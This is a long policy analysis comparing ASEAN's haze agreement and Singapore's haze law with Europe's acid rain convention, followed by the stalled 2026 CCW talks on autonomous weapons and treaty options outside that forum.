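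All the members finally signed a separate agreement on 27 May 2025 to set up the centre in Indonesia. EconoTimes' *ASEAN Leaders Discuss Business Activity Linked to Fire-Related Haze* (2026) reported that the agreement takes effect 60 days after a sixth country deposits its ratification, and that it was still not in force in mid-November 2026. Viet Nam had completed its paperwork by July. Malaysia's arrived on 14 November, after the worst of the year's smoke, and Singapore had said earlier in the month that its own would follow within days. At their November meeting, ASEAN's foreign ministers asked for faster progress, according to The Star's *Asean FMs urge speedy operationalisation of transboundary haze control hub* (2026).

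### Singapore's law against companies abroad

Singapore acted on its own on 5 August 2014, when its parliament passed the Transboundary Haze Pollution Act. The act makes it an offence for a company anywhere to cause or condone a fire that pollutes Singapore's air. It applies to companies, not to Indonesia itself. Many large plantation groups have offices, shareholders or bank accounts in Singapore, which gives Singapore leverage over them that it lacks over the Indonesian government.

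Nobody in Singapore can easily prove who lit a fire hundreds of kilometres away. The Act therefore has the court presume some of the facts:

1. The authorities show that the air in some part of Singapore stayed in the unhealthy range for at least 24 hours.
2. They use satellite images and wind data to show that a fire was burning abroad at about that time and that its smoke was moving towards Singapore. The court then presumes that this smoke contributed to the haze.
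3. They use maps to show which company owns or occupies the burning land. The court presumes that this company caused the fire, and that any firm taking part in its management condoned it.
4. The company can rebut these presumptions or offer a defence. It might show that a natural disaster or a war was the sole cause, that an outsider lit the fire without its knowledge, or that it took reasonable steps to prevent and fight the fire.

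The original maximum fine was S$100,000 a day, up to a total of S$2 million. People who suffered losses could also sue for damages, which had no such cap.

Singapore has used the Act twice, in 2015 and 2026, and had imposed no fines by early November 2026, according to *Errant firms face $20m fine, blocked financial services under proposed changes* (Hamzah and Begum, 2026). In 2015 the National Environment Agency sent notices to six Indonesian companies and asked Asia Pulp & Paper, a large paper group, for information about its suppliers. The following year it obtained a court warrant for an Indonesian company director who had failed to attend an interview. Indonesia protested that Singapore was overreaching. None of these cases went to trial, partly because investigators could not reach the documents and witnesses they needed.

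Commercial pressure worked faster than the courts. In October 2015, several Singapore supermarkets removed Asia Pulp & Paper's products from their shelves after an environmental council suspended a green label for the company's local distributor. The supermarkets didn't need a conviction to act, and the company lost sales at once. But Singapore is a small market for paper, and the episode is weak evidence of whether the company's suppliers changed how they managed fire.

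The 24-hour test also left out a lot of smoke. In early 2026, peat fires in the Malaysian state of Johor sent haze towards Singapore. Fu told Parliament that the government did not investigate because the air pollution index peaked at 69, and the unhealthy range begins at 101. People living beside the fires may have had much worse air, but the Act protects only Singapore.

### The haze of 2026

By late August a strengthening El Niño and weak rains had dried out Sumatra and Kalimantan. On 26 August the meteorological centre raised its alert to Level 3 as smoke from Kalimantan crossed into Malaysia. The king declared a haze emergency in Serian, a district of Sarawak, on 4 September. The authorities lifted it three days later, but the next morning the local air pollution index was back at 302, just inside the hazardous range.

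That day, 8 September, the Malaysian prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said ASEAN had to review how it deals with haze. According to Bernama, he wanted investigators to establish the cause of the fires before anyone assigned blame, and he promised not to defend Malaysian companies that had broken Indonesian law. His government's request for a better system was much milder than a formal complaint that Indonesia had breached the treaty.

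Singapore had periods of unhealthy air between 4 September and 26 October, in its worst haze since 2015, according to CNA's *Parliament debates proposed amendments to Transboundary Haze Pollution Act* (2026). Several Malaysian states closed their schools in early October, according to The Jakarta Post's *ASEAN to discuss tackling transboundary haze ahead of November summit* (2026). Indonesia declined Singapore's offer of firefighting help that month, CNA's *Singapore to push for stronger action against haze as 2027 ASEAN chair* (2026) reported. Article 12 allowed Indonesia to refuse. Indonesia also turned down such offers early in the 2015 crisis, but accepted foreign aircraft and crews weeks later.

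The treaty's parties tentatively scheduled their annual meeting for October in Da Nang, Viet Nam. The parliamentarians' group urged them to use the meeting to "close the enforcement gap" and draft regional rules that would hold companies liable for fires. No decisions from the meeting appear to be public yet.

Meanwhile, Singapore served notices on ten companies based there and appointed a panel of private experts to examine their links to the fires. On 4 November, its parliament amended the haze law in a single sitting. CNA's *Enhanced haze law 'not a silver bullet', international cooperation remains crucial* (2026) reported that the vote was unanimous and that the minister called the stronger law "not a silver bullet". Eco-Business' *Parliament passes transboundary haze pollution bill* reported that her predecessor used the same phrase about the original law in 2014.

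The amendments mostly address problems that had held up the earlier cases. The maximum fine rises tenfold to S$20 million. The government can order a suspected company to hire an assessor from an approved list, and a company that ignores the order can be fined up to the same amount. Officials can serve documents by email or publish them online instead of delivering them by hand, and a trial can go ahead without the accused. Singapore can also act before the smoke arrives. Eco-Business' *Singapore eyes tenfold haze fines, supplier and bank curbs* reports that the amendments also restrict offenders' dealings with suppliers and banks, and that the amendments can apply to the 2026 fires.

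Paying S$20 million (about US$15.6 million) would be painful but affordable for a large palm-oil group, while losing its banks would be much worse. The restrictions on business dealings are therefore probably the most important part of the amendments. They turn the sort of pressure that supermarkets applied in 2015 into law. Proof remains difficult, and Hamzah and Begum note that companies under investigation had already offered the kinds of explanations that the original Act accepts as defences.

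At ASEAN's summit in Manila on 15 November, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a regional platform for sharing information about companies behind the fires. Singapore and Indonesia already have a joint taskforce that could serve as a model. Wong also thanked Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto, for "unprecedented efforts" against the fires, according to *Regional platform to tackle haze among ways for ASEAN to manage differences* (Tham, 2026). ASEAN's secretary-general said he had never heard the leaders discuss haze at such length. Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027 and plans to use the year to improve how members carry out the treaty and get the coordinating centre running, according to *Singapore Will Push For Stronger Action Against Transboundary Haze as ASEAN Chair* (Herlina KD, 2026).

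### Whether the fires declined after 2015

The burned area varies so much with rainfall that only dry years can be fairly compared. The Indonesian environment ministry estimates that fires burned about 2.6 million hectares in 2015, 1.6 million in 2019 and 1.2 million in 2023. In the wetter years from 2020 to 2022, the total stayed below 400,000 hectares a year. The dry-year figures suggest a real decline, though the droughts differed in strength and 2015 had by far the strongest El Niño of the three. The official numbers may also be too low. Researchers who used sharper satellite images mapped about 3.1 million burned hectares for 2019, almost twice the ministry's figure.

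Indonesia had strong reasons of its own to act. The World Bank estimated that the 2015 fires cost the country $16 billion, more than it could hope to gain from new plantations on the burned land. In 2016 the government created an agency to restore drained peat and tightened its rules against clearing and draining more. Workers blocked canals to raise the water level, and police and companies patrolled more actively. Some large palm oil buyers had also begun to refuse supplies from newly cleared peat.

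Rainfall explains much of the variation in haze from year to year, but it cannot easily explain why the haze was so much milder in 2023 than in 2015, since both were El Niño years. Peat protection probably explains some of the improvement. The treaty's contribution is harder to identify. Indonesia had ratified the treaty before the 2015 fires, and afterwards it adopted national measures that the treaty did not specify and no ASEAN body checked.

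The improvement also proved fragile. ASEAN reported about 10 per cent more hotspots in the south of the region by early September 2025 than a year before, but about 25 per cent fewer in the Mekong during its dry season. The peat restoration agency's mandate had run out at the end of 2024. An El Niño followed in 2026. Singapore, which had largely escaped the smoke in 2023, had nearly eight weeks of recurrent haze that year, although its air is an imperfect guide to how much burned because it depends on the wind.

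### Weak rules or unused ones

In *Can ASEAN be free of transboundary haze by 2030?*, Tan (2026) counts eight severe haze episodes since 1994 and argues that patient diplomacy has preserved harmony in ASEAN but has not stopped the fires. People who agree on that record draw opposite conclusions about the treaty.

Many critics think the agreement needs enforcement. Experts quoted in CNA's *Malaysia wants ASEAN to rethink its haze pact* (2026) doubt that the region can meet its goal of ending transboundary haze by 2030 without more enforcement. Lee Lam Thye, a Malaysian activist, has called for a regional plan with deadlines, measurable targets and shared evidence against offenders. The treaty's history supports the critics, since Indonesia faced no penalty for staying out for twelve years or for the fires after it joined.

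Others think ASEAN should use its existing tools. Ong and Mahmood (2026) argue in *ASEAN has the tools to tackle the haze crisis* that it does not need a new treaty. A lecturer at Andalas University in Indonesia, writing in The Jakarta Post, also wants governments to enforce their existing commitments. He suggests that neighbours press Indonesia through ASEAN, publish more data on fires and government responses, and work together on firefighting and peat. In his view, Indonesia already has laws against burning but has difficulty enforcing them.

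This second group is right that the neighbours have left much undone. No government is publicly known to have used the treaty's dispute article over a haze episode. Singapore strongly supported the coordinating centre but had not ratified the agreement establishing it when the smoke arrived in 2026. The members could have opened the centre by then without amending the treaty.

But the treaty's tools for dealing directly with a fire all depend on the government of the country where it is burning, which decides whether to accept firefighters, how fully to answer a neighbour's questions and whether to prosecute a company. More meetings might make a refusal embarrassing, but refusing would still not breach the treaty. The treaty is therefore weakest when Indonesia doesn't want help.

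Adding penalties would not solve this quickly, since Indonesia would have to agree to them and took twelve years to accept a treaty that had none. Singapore's law needs no other government's consent, and it exposes companies to losses where they raise money. But enforcing it still depends on evidence from Indonesia, especially reliable records of who controls the land. Wong's proposed platform could supply some of that evidence if Indonesia agrees to share its concession maps.

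## Europe's acid rain convention

When governments signed Europe's convention on acid rain in 1979, it was almost as weak as ASEAN's haze agreement, which sets no limit on smoke. ASEAN's members have never added a protocol with such a limit. Members of the European convention have since added eight protocols, most with binding limits on pollution, and Europe's sulphur emissions have fallen by about 80 per cent. Economists still disagree about how much of that fall the treaty caused.

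### How Norway and Sweden got a treaty

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which turns to acid in the air and comes down in rain and snow. Southern Norway and Sweden lie downwind of Britain and the continent, and their thin soils over granite neutralise little acid. By the 1960s fish were disappearing from their lakes and rivers. Britain had made this worse by building power stations with tall chimneys, which cleared the air nearby but sent the sulphur further. The Nordic countries could cut their own emissions, but most of the sulphur came from abroad.

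Sweden could not use port access or a large market to put pressure on other countries, so it began with the science. It raised the problem of acid rain at the UN environment conference it hosted in 1972, where several governments doubted that sulphur could travel far enough to cause damage in other countries. Isaksen's *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (2018) reports that studies over the next five years confirmed that it did.

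In 1975 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, called for all-European talks on the environment, and the Nordic governments proposed acid rain as the subject. The talks took place in the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which included both Cold War blocs and North America. Western governments that might have ignored Norway were reluctant to spoil one of the few negotiations between East and West.

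Britain and West Germany still refused to accept numerical cuts, so the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which 32 countries signed in November 1979 (UNECE, 2019), contains none. Its parties promise only to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and to reduce it over time where they can. Byrne (2015), in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, quotes a lawyer who complained at the time that the convention had no goals, timetables or enforcement. The negotiators also deliberately left out any rule on liability for damage. But the parties agreed to share information, consult one another, pay for research and keep meeting, and the later protocols came out of those meetings.

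### Turning a complaint into a figure

The convention's most useful instrument was a monitoring network, the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP), which began in 1977. The parties agreed in 1984, in their first protocol, to share its costs. EMEP works out how much of each country's pollution lands in each other country:

1. Governments report how much sulphur their power stations, factories and vehicles emit.
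2. Measuring stations across Europe record the sulphur in the air and rain.
3. Scientists combine the emissions with weather records in a computer model that tracks the sulphur until it lands. They compare the results with the stations' measurements.
4. They calculate each country's contribution separately and enter it in a source-receptor table, which shows where the pollution came from and where it fell.

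The table below does this for three imaginary countries, in thousands of tonnes of sulphur a year.

| Emitting country | Total emitted | Lands in Upwind | Lands in Midland | Lands in Downwind | Lands at sea or elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwind | 1,000 | 400 | 150 | 120 | 330 |
| Midland | 600 | 60 | 240 | 90 | 210 |
| Downwind | 100 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total received** | | **465** | **395** | **250** | |

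Downwind receives 250 units, of which 210, or 84 per cent, come from abroad. If it closed every chimney, its acid rain would fall by only 16 per cent. If Upwind cut its emissions by 30 per cent, Downwind would receive 36 fewer units, a reduction of about 14 per cent. The table lets Downwind show Upwind how much of the damage Upwind causes and what a given cut would achieve. Without it, Downwind could only complain that foreign smoke was killing its fish. Norway was in a similar position, with roughly nine-tenths of its sulphur coming from other countries.

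EMEP ran one modelling centre in Oslo and another in Moscow, which made it harder for either bloc to dismiss the results. The figures depended on what governments reported, so a government that understated its emissions would appear to export less pollution, though the measuring stations provided a partial check. The convention, in the FCDO's printed text (1983), defines the pollution it covers as coming from so far away that its individual sources generally can't be identified. EMEP's national totals were enough for a treaty between governments, but Singapore has to link smoke to a particular company before it can prosecute.

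### Protocols for the willing

Because a protocol binds only the states that ratify it, a group that wants stricter rules can adopt them without waiting for the rest. The convention's members have usually decided by consensus, but a government that dislikes a protocol has less reason to block it if it can stay out.

Norway, Sweden and some like-minded governments first used this freedom in 1984, when they promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent and became known as the 30% Club. Byrne credits this non-binding promise with embarrassing the governments that stayed out and shaping the treaty that followed. West Germany, one of the members, had switched to supporting cuts in 1982 after scientists reported that acid rain was damaging German forests.

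The Helsinki Protocol of July 1985 made the promise legally binding. Each party had to reduce its sulphur emissions, "or their transboundary fluxes", by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. The Soviet Union wanted the words about fluxes because they let it comply by cutting only the pollution that crossed its western border. Britain, the United States, Poland, Spain and Yugoslavia were among those that refused to join. The British and Americans objected that a 1980 baseline ignored cuts they had made in the 1970s. Britain also disputed the science, and Poland relied heavily on coal.

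The protocol's parties met the target. According to Byrne, some scholars attribute this mainly to the decline of heavy industry and to energy policies that governments adopted for other reasons. The target was also the same percentage cut for every party, regardless of where the sulphur landed or what it cost to remove, so the cheapest and most useful cuts might not happen.

Meanwhile, Britain's position shifted. Its electricity and coal boards had funded a study by the British, Norwegian and Swedish science academies. The results were difficult to reject because Britain had paid for the research and scientists from the countries complaining about its pollution had taken part. In 1986, as the evidence accumulated, the government agreed to fit sulphur scrubbers at three large power stations.

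A similar promise about nitrogen oxides, which come largely from vehicles and power stations, achieved little. The Sofia Protocol of 1988 required most parties only to return to 1987 levels by the end of 1994. Twelve governments signed a separate declaration promising a 30 per cent cut by 1998, and Byrne reports that only three achieved it. He suggests that states felt little pressure to comply because environmental groups had been the main advocates of the declaration, whereas Nordic governments had led the sulphur campaign.

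### From a flat cut to critical loads

The parties based the targets in their second sulphur treaty, the Oslo Protocol of 1994, on critical loads, the amounts of pollution that soils and waters could take without significant harm. Scientists divided Europe into a grid and estimated the critical load for each square. They compared these limits with EMEP's figures and used a model called RAINS to search for the cheapest combination of national cuts that would bring pollution closer to the limits.

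The three imaginary countries show why this produces different targets. Suppose Downwind can absorb 100 units of sulphur a year but receives 250, leaving a gap of 150. A 30 per cent cut by all three countries would remove 75, or half the gap. Closing the gap by 60 per cent means removing 90. One way is for Midland to cut its emissions by half, Upwind by 30 per cent and Downwind by 25 per cent, which together remove 91. Midland and Upwind would each emit 300 fewer units, but Midland's cut would help Downwind more because a larger share of its sulphur lands there. The real calculation also included the cost of each cut and the damage in every other square of the grid.

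The negotiators aimed to close the gap by 60 per cent. To limit costs, they excluded the most sensitive 5 per cent of ecosystems in each square, and they then agreed on weaker cuts than the scientists had modelled. Isaksen reviews a simulation in which the Oslo targets were close to what each country would have chosen in its own interest. This suggests that the science helped governments divide up the cuts but did not lead them to cut much more than they wanted to.

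Differentiated targets brought in some governments that had refused to join the Helsinki Protocol, including Britain, Poland, Greece and Ireland. Britain accepted an 80 per cent cut from 1980 levels by 2010. It had already begun to replace coal with North Sea gas, so the target was much easier to accept than 30 per cent had been in 1985.

### The committee that reviews compliance

The Oslo Protocol also created an Implementation Committee, which came to oversee compliance with all the protocols. It checks whether governments have reported their emissions and met their targets. A party can bring a case against another party or against itself, and the convention's secretariat can refer cases too. The committee looks for the cause of the problem and recommends a remedy to the Executive Body, where all the parties meet. The Executive Body then decides what to say to the government concerned.

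The convention's compliance system cannot impose penalties. Its decisions use phrases such as "express disappointment" or "note with concern", and some governments have received several about the same failure. Norway reported itself in the early 2000s because vapour from loading crude oil had kept it above its limit for volatile organic compounds, which help to form smog. Governments may be more willing to report themselves when they expect help with a plan rather than a fine.

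The committee's clearest success was with reporting. Byrne notes that the share of required reports received under the nitrogen protocol rose from 82 per cent in 1998 to 99 per cent in 2003. Emission targets are harder to meet than reporting deadlines, and the European Union can press its members to meet them more forcefully than the committee can. Members that break EU air pollution law can face cases before the European Court of Justice. No state has used the convention's own formal dispute procedure.

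### Did the treaty cause the cuts?

Syke, the Finnish environment institute, reports that European sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 80 per cent since the 1990s. Developments other than the convention may also have contributed. France replaced oil and coal with nuclear power, and Britain's newly privatised electricity companies turned to gas because it was cheap. Heavy industry in Eastern Europe collapsed after 1989. West Germany ordered its power stations to install scrubbers in 1983, when dying forests had become a major political issue there.

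Governments also chose whether to join, and those that expected their emissions to fall anyway risked the least by joining. France was already building its nuclear plants when it joined the 30% Club. Simply comparing members with non-members would therefore attribute cuts to the treaty that had other causes.

Several early studies found that the Helsinki Protocol had reduced emissions. *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Ringquist and Kostadinova 2005) used data on 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994 and tried to correct for the fact that governments chose whether to join. It found that countries that ratified cut their emissions significantly, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect.

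Aakvik and Tjøtta compared changes in sulphur emissions between countries that had and had not ratified the Helsinki and Oslo Protocols, using data on 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. In a 2007 draft of *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, they estimated that the Helsinki Protocol cut emissions by about 3 per cent a year and the Oslo Protocol by about 4 per cent. In the version published in 2011, they allowed each country's emissions to follow their own curved trend and found no significant effect from either protocol.

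Isaksen thinks those trends hid the effect. If a treaty gradually lowers a country's emissions, a curve fitted to those emissions will bend down too, and the calculation will count the treaty's effect as part of the country's normal path. She instead built a "synthetic" twin for each country that ratified, a weighted mix of countries that had not, chosen to closely match that country's emissions before the treaty. Her data covered the whole world from 1970 to 2008, so she could use countries outside Europe. She left out Germany and the countries that the Soviet collapse had disrupted most.

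Measuring from 1980, Isaksen found that sulphur emissions in the Helsinki countries were 23 per cent below those of their twins after five years and 22 per cent below after ten. When she measured from 1987, the year the protocol took effect, the difference was small and statistically insignificant. The whole gap had opened by 1985, the year governments signed the protocol. Isaksen argues that they acted in anticipation, because the 1979 convention was chiefly about sulphur and a 1980 baseline meant early cuts would count. She acknowledges that countries may instead have been more willing to ratify because their emissions were already falling. France's nuclear programme fits that explanation well. Her result is reasonable evidence that the convention and the campaign around it mattered, but little evidence that the binding 30 per cent target did.

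The evidence is more consistent for nitrogen oxides. Isaksen found emissions 11 per cent lower after five years and 18 per cent lower after ten in countries that ratified the Sofia Protocol. Bratberg and colleagues had earlier studied 23 European countries and found that ratifiers cut their emissions by about 2.1 percentage points a year more than other countries. These reductions are surprising because the protocol mainly required countries to freeze their emissions, and they suggest that a modest binding limit can change what governments do.

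European Union law is only partly a rival explanation, because the EU adopted some of it to carry out the convention. A 1988 directive limited sulphur emissions from large power stations, including those in Britain and Spain, which had refused to join the Helsinki Protocol. If the treaty helped produce that directive, it also reduced emissions in countries that researchers counted as unaffected, and studies confined to Europe would understate its effect. But the directive owed much to West Germany, which did not want its industry to pay for scrubbers when its neighbours' industries did not.

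### The Gothenburg Protocol up to 2026

In 1999 the parties adopted the Gothenburg Protocol, a single agreement that set national ceilings for sulphur, nitrogen oxides, volatile organic compounds and ammonia. It took effect in 2005. They amended it in 2012 to add fine particles and new targets for 2020, but Byrne judges that the new targets went little further than governments' existing plans. The amended version took effect in October 2019, according to Agence Europe, and DevelopmentAid counts 28 parties, including the EU, Britain, Canada and the United States.

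The convention has 51 parties, but Russia, Belarus and Ukraine stopped ratifying new protocols after 1990, and Turkey has not joined any protocol that limits a pollutant. Byrne blames the cost of increasingly complex rules and the failure of richer members to offer enough money and technology. Opt-in protocols thus let Western Europe adopt new rules that much of the east did not join.

The parties are now revising the protocol again. AirClim's *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision* reports that in December 2025 they agreed to base new national targets on halving damage to health and ecosystems across the region by 2040, compared with 2015. They have not settled whether the ecosystem goal refers to the most sensitive ecosystems or those of medium sensitivity. Choosing the most sensitive would require much deeper cuts in ammonia from farms. Britain wants the farming rules to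 be voluntary guidance.

How much of a treaty is binding also affects which countries will join. The Council of the European Union's *Convention on Long Range Transboundary Air Pollution (CLRTAP)* (2026) describes the large number of technical requirements as one of the main barriers to ratification. In May 2026 the EU proposed keeping binding national targets but limiting the mandatory technical rules to the most important sources of pollution. Countries with poor emissions data could start with interim targets.

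At the same talks, the EU supported extending the negotiations to 2028. A presentation by TFEIP, the convention's task force on emissions data, suggests that the parties could finish by December 2028. They were due to settle the timetable at the Executive Body's meeting in Geneva on 7–10 December 2026.

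## Autonomous weapons: regional declarations in a consensus forum

In November 2026, the United States and Russia blocked negotiations on a binding autonomous weapons treaty that a clear majority supported. They could do this because any member of the forum can block a decision. Under Europe's air convention, by contrast, a government that dislikes a new protocol can usually stay out and let the others write it. Most of the weapons treaty's supporters do not make such weapons, and many had already set out their position in regional declarations.

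### Ten years of talks in Geneva

An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without human intervention, according to *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. A drone is an autonomous weapon if a soldier only sends it to search an area and its software decides which vehicle to strike, but not if the soldier watches its video and chooses what to hit. The user of an autonomous weapon may not know who or what it will hit, or when.

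Autonomous weapons do not need frontier AI. A small chip that recognises vehicles can be enough. Many more countries can therefore build them than can train a leading general-purpose model. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike on their own had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widespread (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

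Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and a separate protocol for each type of weapon it covers. Its best precedent is the 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers before armies regularly used them. The United States, Russia and China all eventually joined that protocol. Supporters of the CCW can therefore argue that a rule made there might bind the main producers, although none of those producers wanted blinding lasers very much.

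The talks began as informal meetings and moved to a group of government experts in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven non-binding principles. Human Rights Watch (2024) accuses a handful of military powers of repeatedly using the consensus rule to block treaty negotiations. But in 2023 the parties asked the experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair turned these elements into a draft that changed from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries said it was good enough to start negotiating from, and a year later more than 70 said so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

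Most supporters want to ban weapons that people cannot adequately control or use lawfully, and to restrict the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they can operate. Russia and the United States reply that existing law is sufficient, as The Irish Times (2026) reported. That law requires armies to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. But it is based on the assumption that a person makes those judgements, and it doesn't specify how much of the decision a commander may leave to software.

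### Four regional texts

In February 2023, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and issued the Belén Communiqué. They promised to promote the urgent negotiation of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, with prohibitions and regulations. The Ibero-American Summit, which also includes Spain and Portugal, endorsed the communiqué a month later, as the ICRC noted. That September, the Caribbean Community adopted a declaration in Trinidad and Tobago calling for much the same treaty. West African states followed in April 2024 with the Freetown Communiqué, issued at a regional conference in Sierra Leone.

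ASEAN's defence ministers were more cautious in February 2025. Their joint statement on AI in defence encourages members to share experience and use the technology responsibly, but it does not call for a treaty or a ban.

None of the four texts is legally binding. The first three commit governments to campaign for a global treaty, but do not bar those governments' armies from buying autonomous weapons or foreign powers from stationing them in the region. In 1967, by contrast, Latin American states first bound themselves to renounce nuclear weapons and then asked the nuclear powers to respect that. The newer declarations were much quicker to agree, but they contain no commitments for outside powers to sign.

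The regional declarations helped to organise a diplomatic bloc. Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago and Sierra Leone, which hosted the three regional meetings, all co-sponsored the 2025 General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the seven states that proposed treaty negotiations in 2026. These governments might have taken the same positions anyway, since several had long records on disarmament.

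### Majorities in the General Assembly

The General Assembly offered two things that the CCW could not. It decides by vote, and it includes dozens of countries that have never joined the CCW, several of them in the Caribbean. Austria led a group of states that brought the first resolution on autonomous weapons there in 2023. The Assembly has since adopted one each year, with these results up to 2025:

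| Year | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the third. China abstained in 2025, along with Türkiye, Poland and four others, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). In October 2026 a new resolution received 163 votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

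These majorities overstate the support for a treaty, because the resolutions asked for little. The first requested a report from the Secretary-General. The second arranged consultations in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. The third only encouraged further exchanges and called on the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots called this a modest approach and was disappointed that the resolution did not launch negotiations (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). A better measure is the campaign's count during the 2026 review conference, which found that 98 states supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one.

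The Assembly could open treaty negotiations itself by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. That treaty had 74 parties by October 2025, none of which has nuclear weapons.

### The review conference of November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president called in 2023 for governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, was the last realistic chance even to start negotiations by that deadline. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.

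On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, said delegates had to meet informally for the whole week (Deen 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. He reports that by Thursday evening the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". Supporters made further concessions on Friday, including a text that mixed binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, they were still asking to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words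 and to "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument by consensus. They will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the outcome as a significant step forward. The wording supports his view, since the 2023 mandate covered only elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. But a single government can still block the text, the recommendation and the final adoption. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

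Neither Russia nor the United States would have had to ratify a protocol. They probably resisted one because it would still set a standard that other governments, and their own citizens, could hold them to. If so, supporters have some reason to write a treaty without them.

### How states banned landmines and cluster munitions

States have twice negotiated a treaty outside the CCW after talks there were blocked. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban that nobody had yet negotiated. Only governments that accepted the aim of a ban took full part in the talks, and they could make decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and withdrew when the others refused.

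In Ottawa, 122 governments signed the treaty. Members may not use, make, stockpile or trade anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, though they can ask for more time to clear it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out.

Norway followed the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. It invited willing states to Oslo after a CCW conference in 2006 refused to open treaty negotiations. They agreed on a ban in Dublin in May 2008, and 94 states signed it in Oslo that December, again without the largest military powers. In 2011 the United States backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have allowed many cluster munitions. About fifty states objected and blocked it under the same consensus rule that had earlier protected the producers.

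Some evidence suggests that the landmine treaty influenced states outside it. More than fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines. By the early 2020s the Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by campaigners, counted about a dozen that still did or kept the right to. Open trade in the mines almost ended, even among non-members. The United States has made none since 1997 and has hardly used any since the 1991 Gulf War. But it stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty did not cause all of this restraint.

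Part of the pressure against cluster munitions fell on companies. Several governments and many investors stopped putting money into firms that made them. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped production in 2016, citing the political climate and falling orders. The treaty could thus discourage companies from making a weapon even in a country that had not joined.

Governments outside the treaties had mostly given up weapons they did not need at the time, and much of that restraint failed when the weapons became useful again. Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022, and both armies have fired cluster munitions. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and agreed to send anti-personnel mines in 2024.

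The war then led some members to leave as well. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, arguing that they needed mines to slow a possible invasion by Russia, which had never accepted the ban. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the landmine treaty.

A member that leaves the landmine treaty must give six months' notice, and its withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war. Ukraine therefore could not leave during its war with Russia, and in July 2025 it announced instead that it was suspending the treaty, a step the text does not provide for. Most governments continued to support the ban, and in December 2025 the General Assembly backed it by 159 votes to 1, with Russia opposed and 19 states abstaining.

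A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face stronger resistance than the landmine treaty did. Many armies had come to see mines as replaceable, whereas autonomy in drones is becoming more useful. Jamming can cut the link between a pilot and a drone, but a drone that can finish the attack by itself still reaches its target. Frontline states might not join at all. Poland, which has just left the landmine treaty, abstained on the 2025 resolution about autonomous weapons.

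A treaty among willing states could still keep autonomous weapons out of their own armies and encourage banks to avoid the manufacturers. Rauf expects its supporters to wait for the results of the 2027–2028 talks before deciding whether to move. Løvold thinks they should already be looking elsewhere. If they wait two years, more armies will buy the weapons and build their plans around them. But a treaty written now would almost certainly lack the United States and Russia, and some of the 98 states may support negotiations only if those two take part.

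### A Southeast Asian agreement on lethal AI

Southeast Asia could also act as a region. One proposal is for a narrow, time-bound agreement on lethal AI, modelled on the Bangkok Treaty that created the region's nuclear-free zone. Members would promise not to make, buy or host weapons that choose human targets for themselves, and outside powers could sign a protocol promising to respect the agreement. It would not cover civilian AI or other military software, such as programs for logistics or translation.

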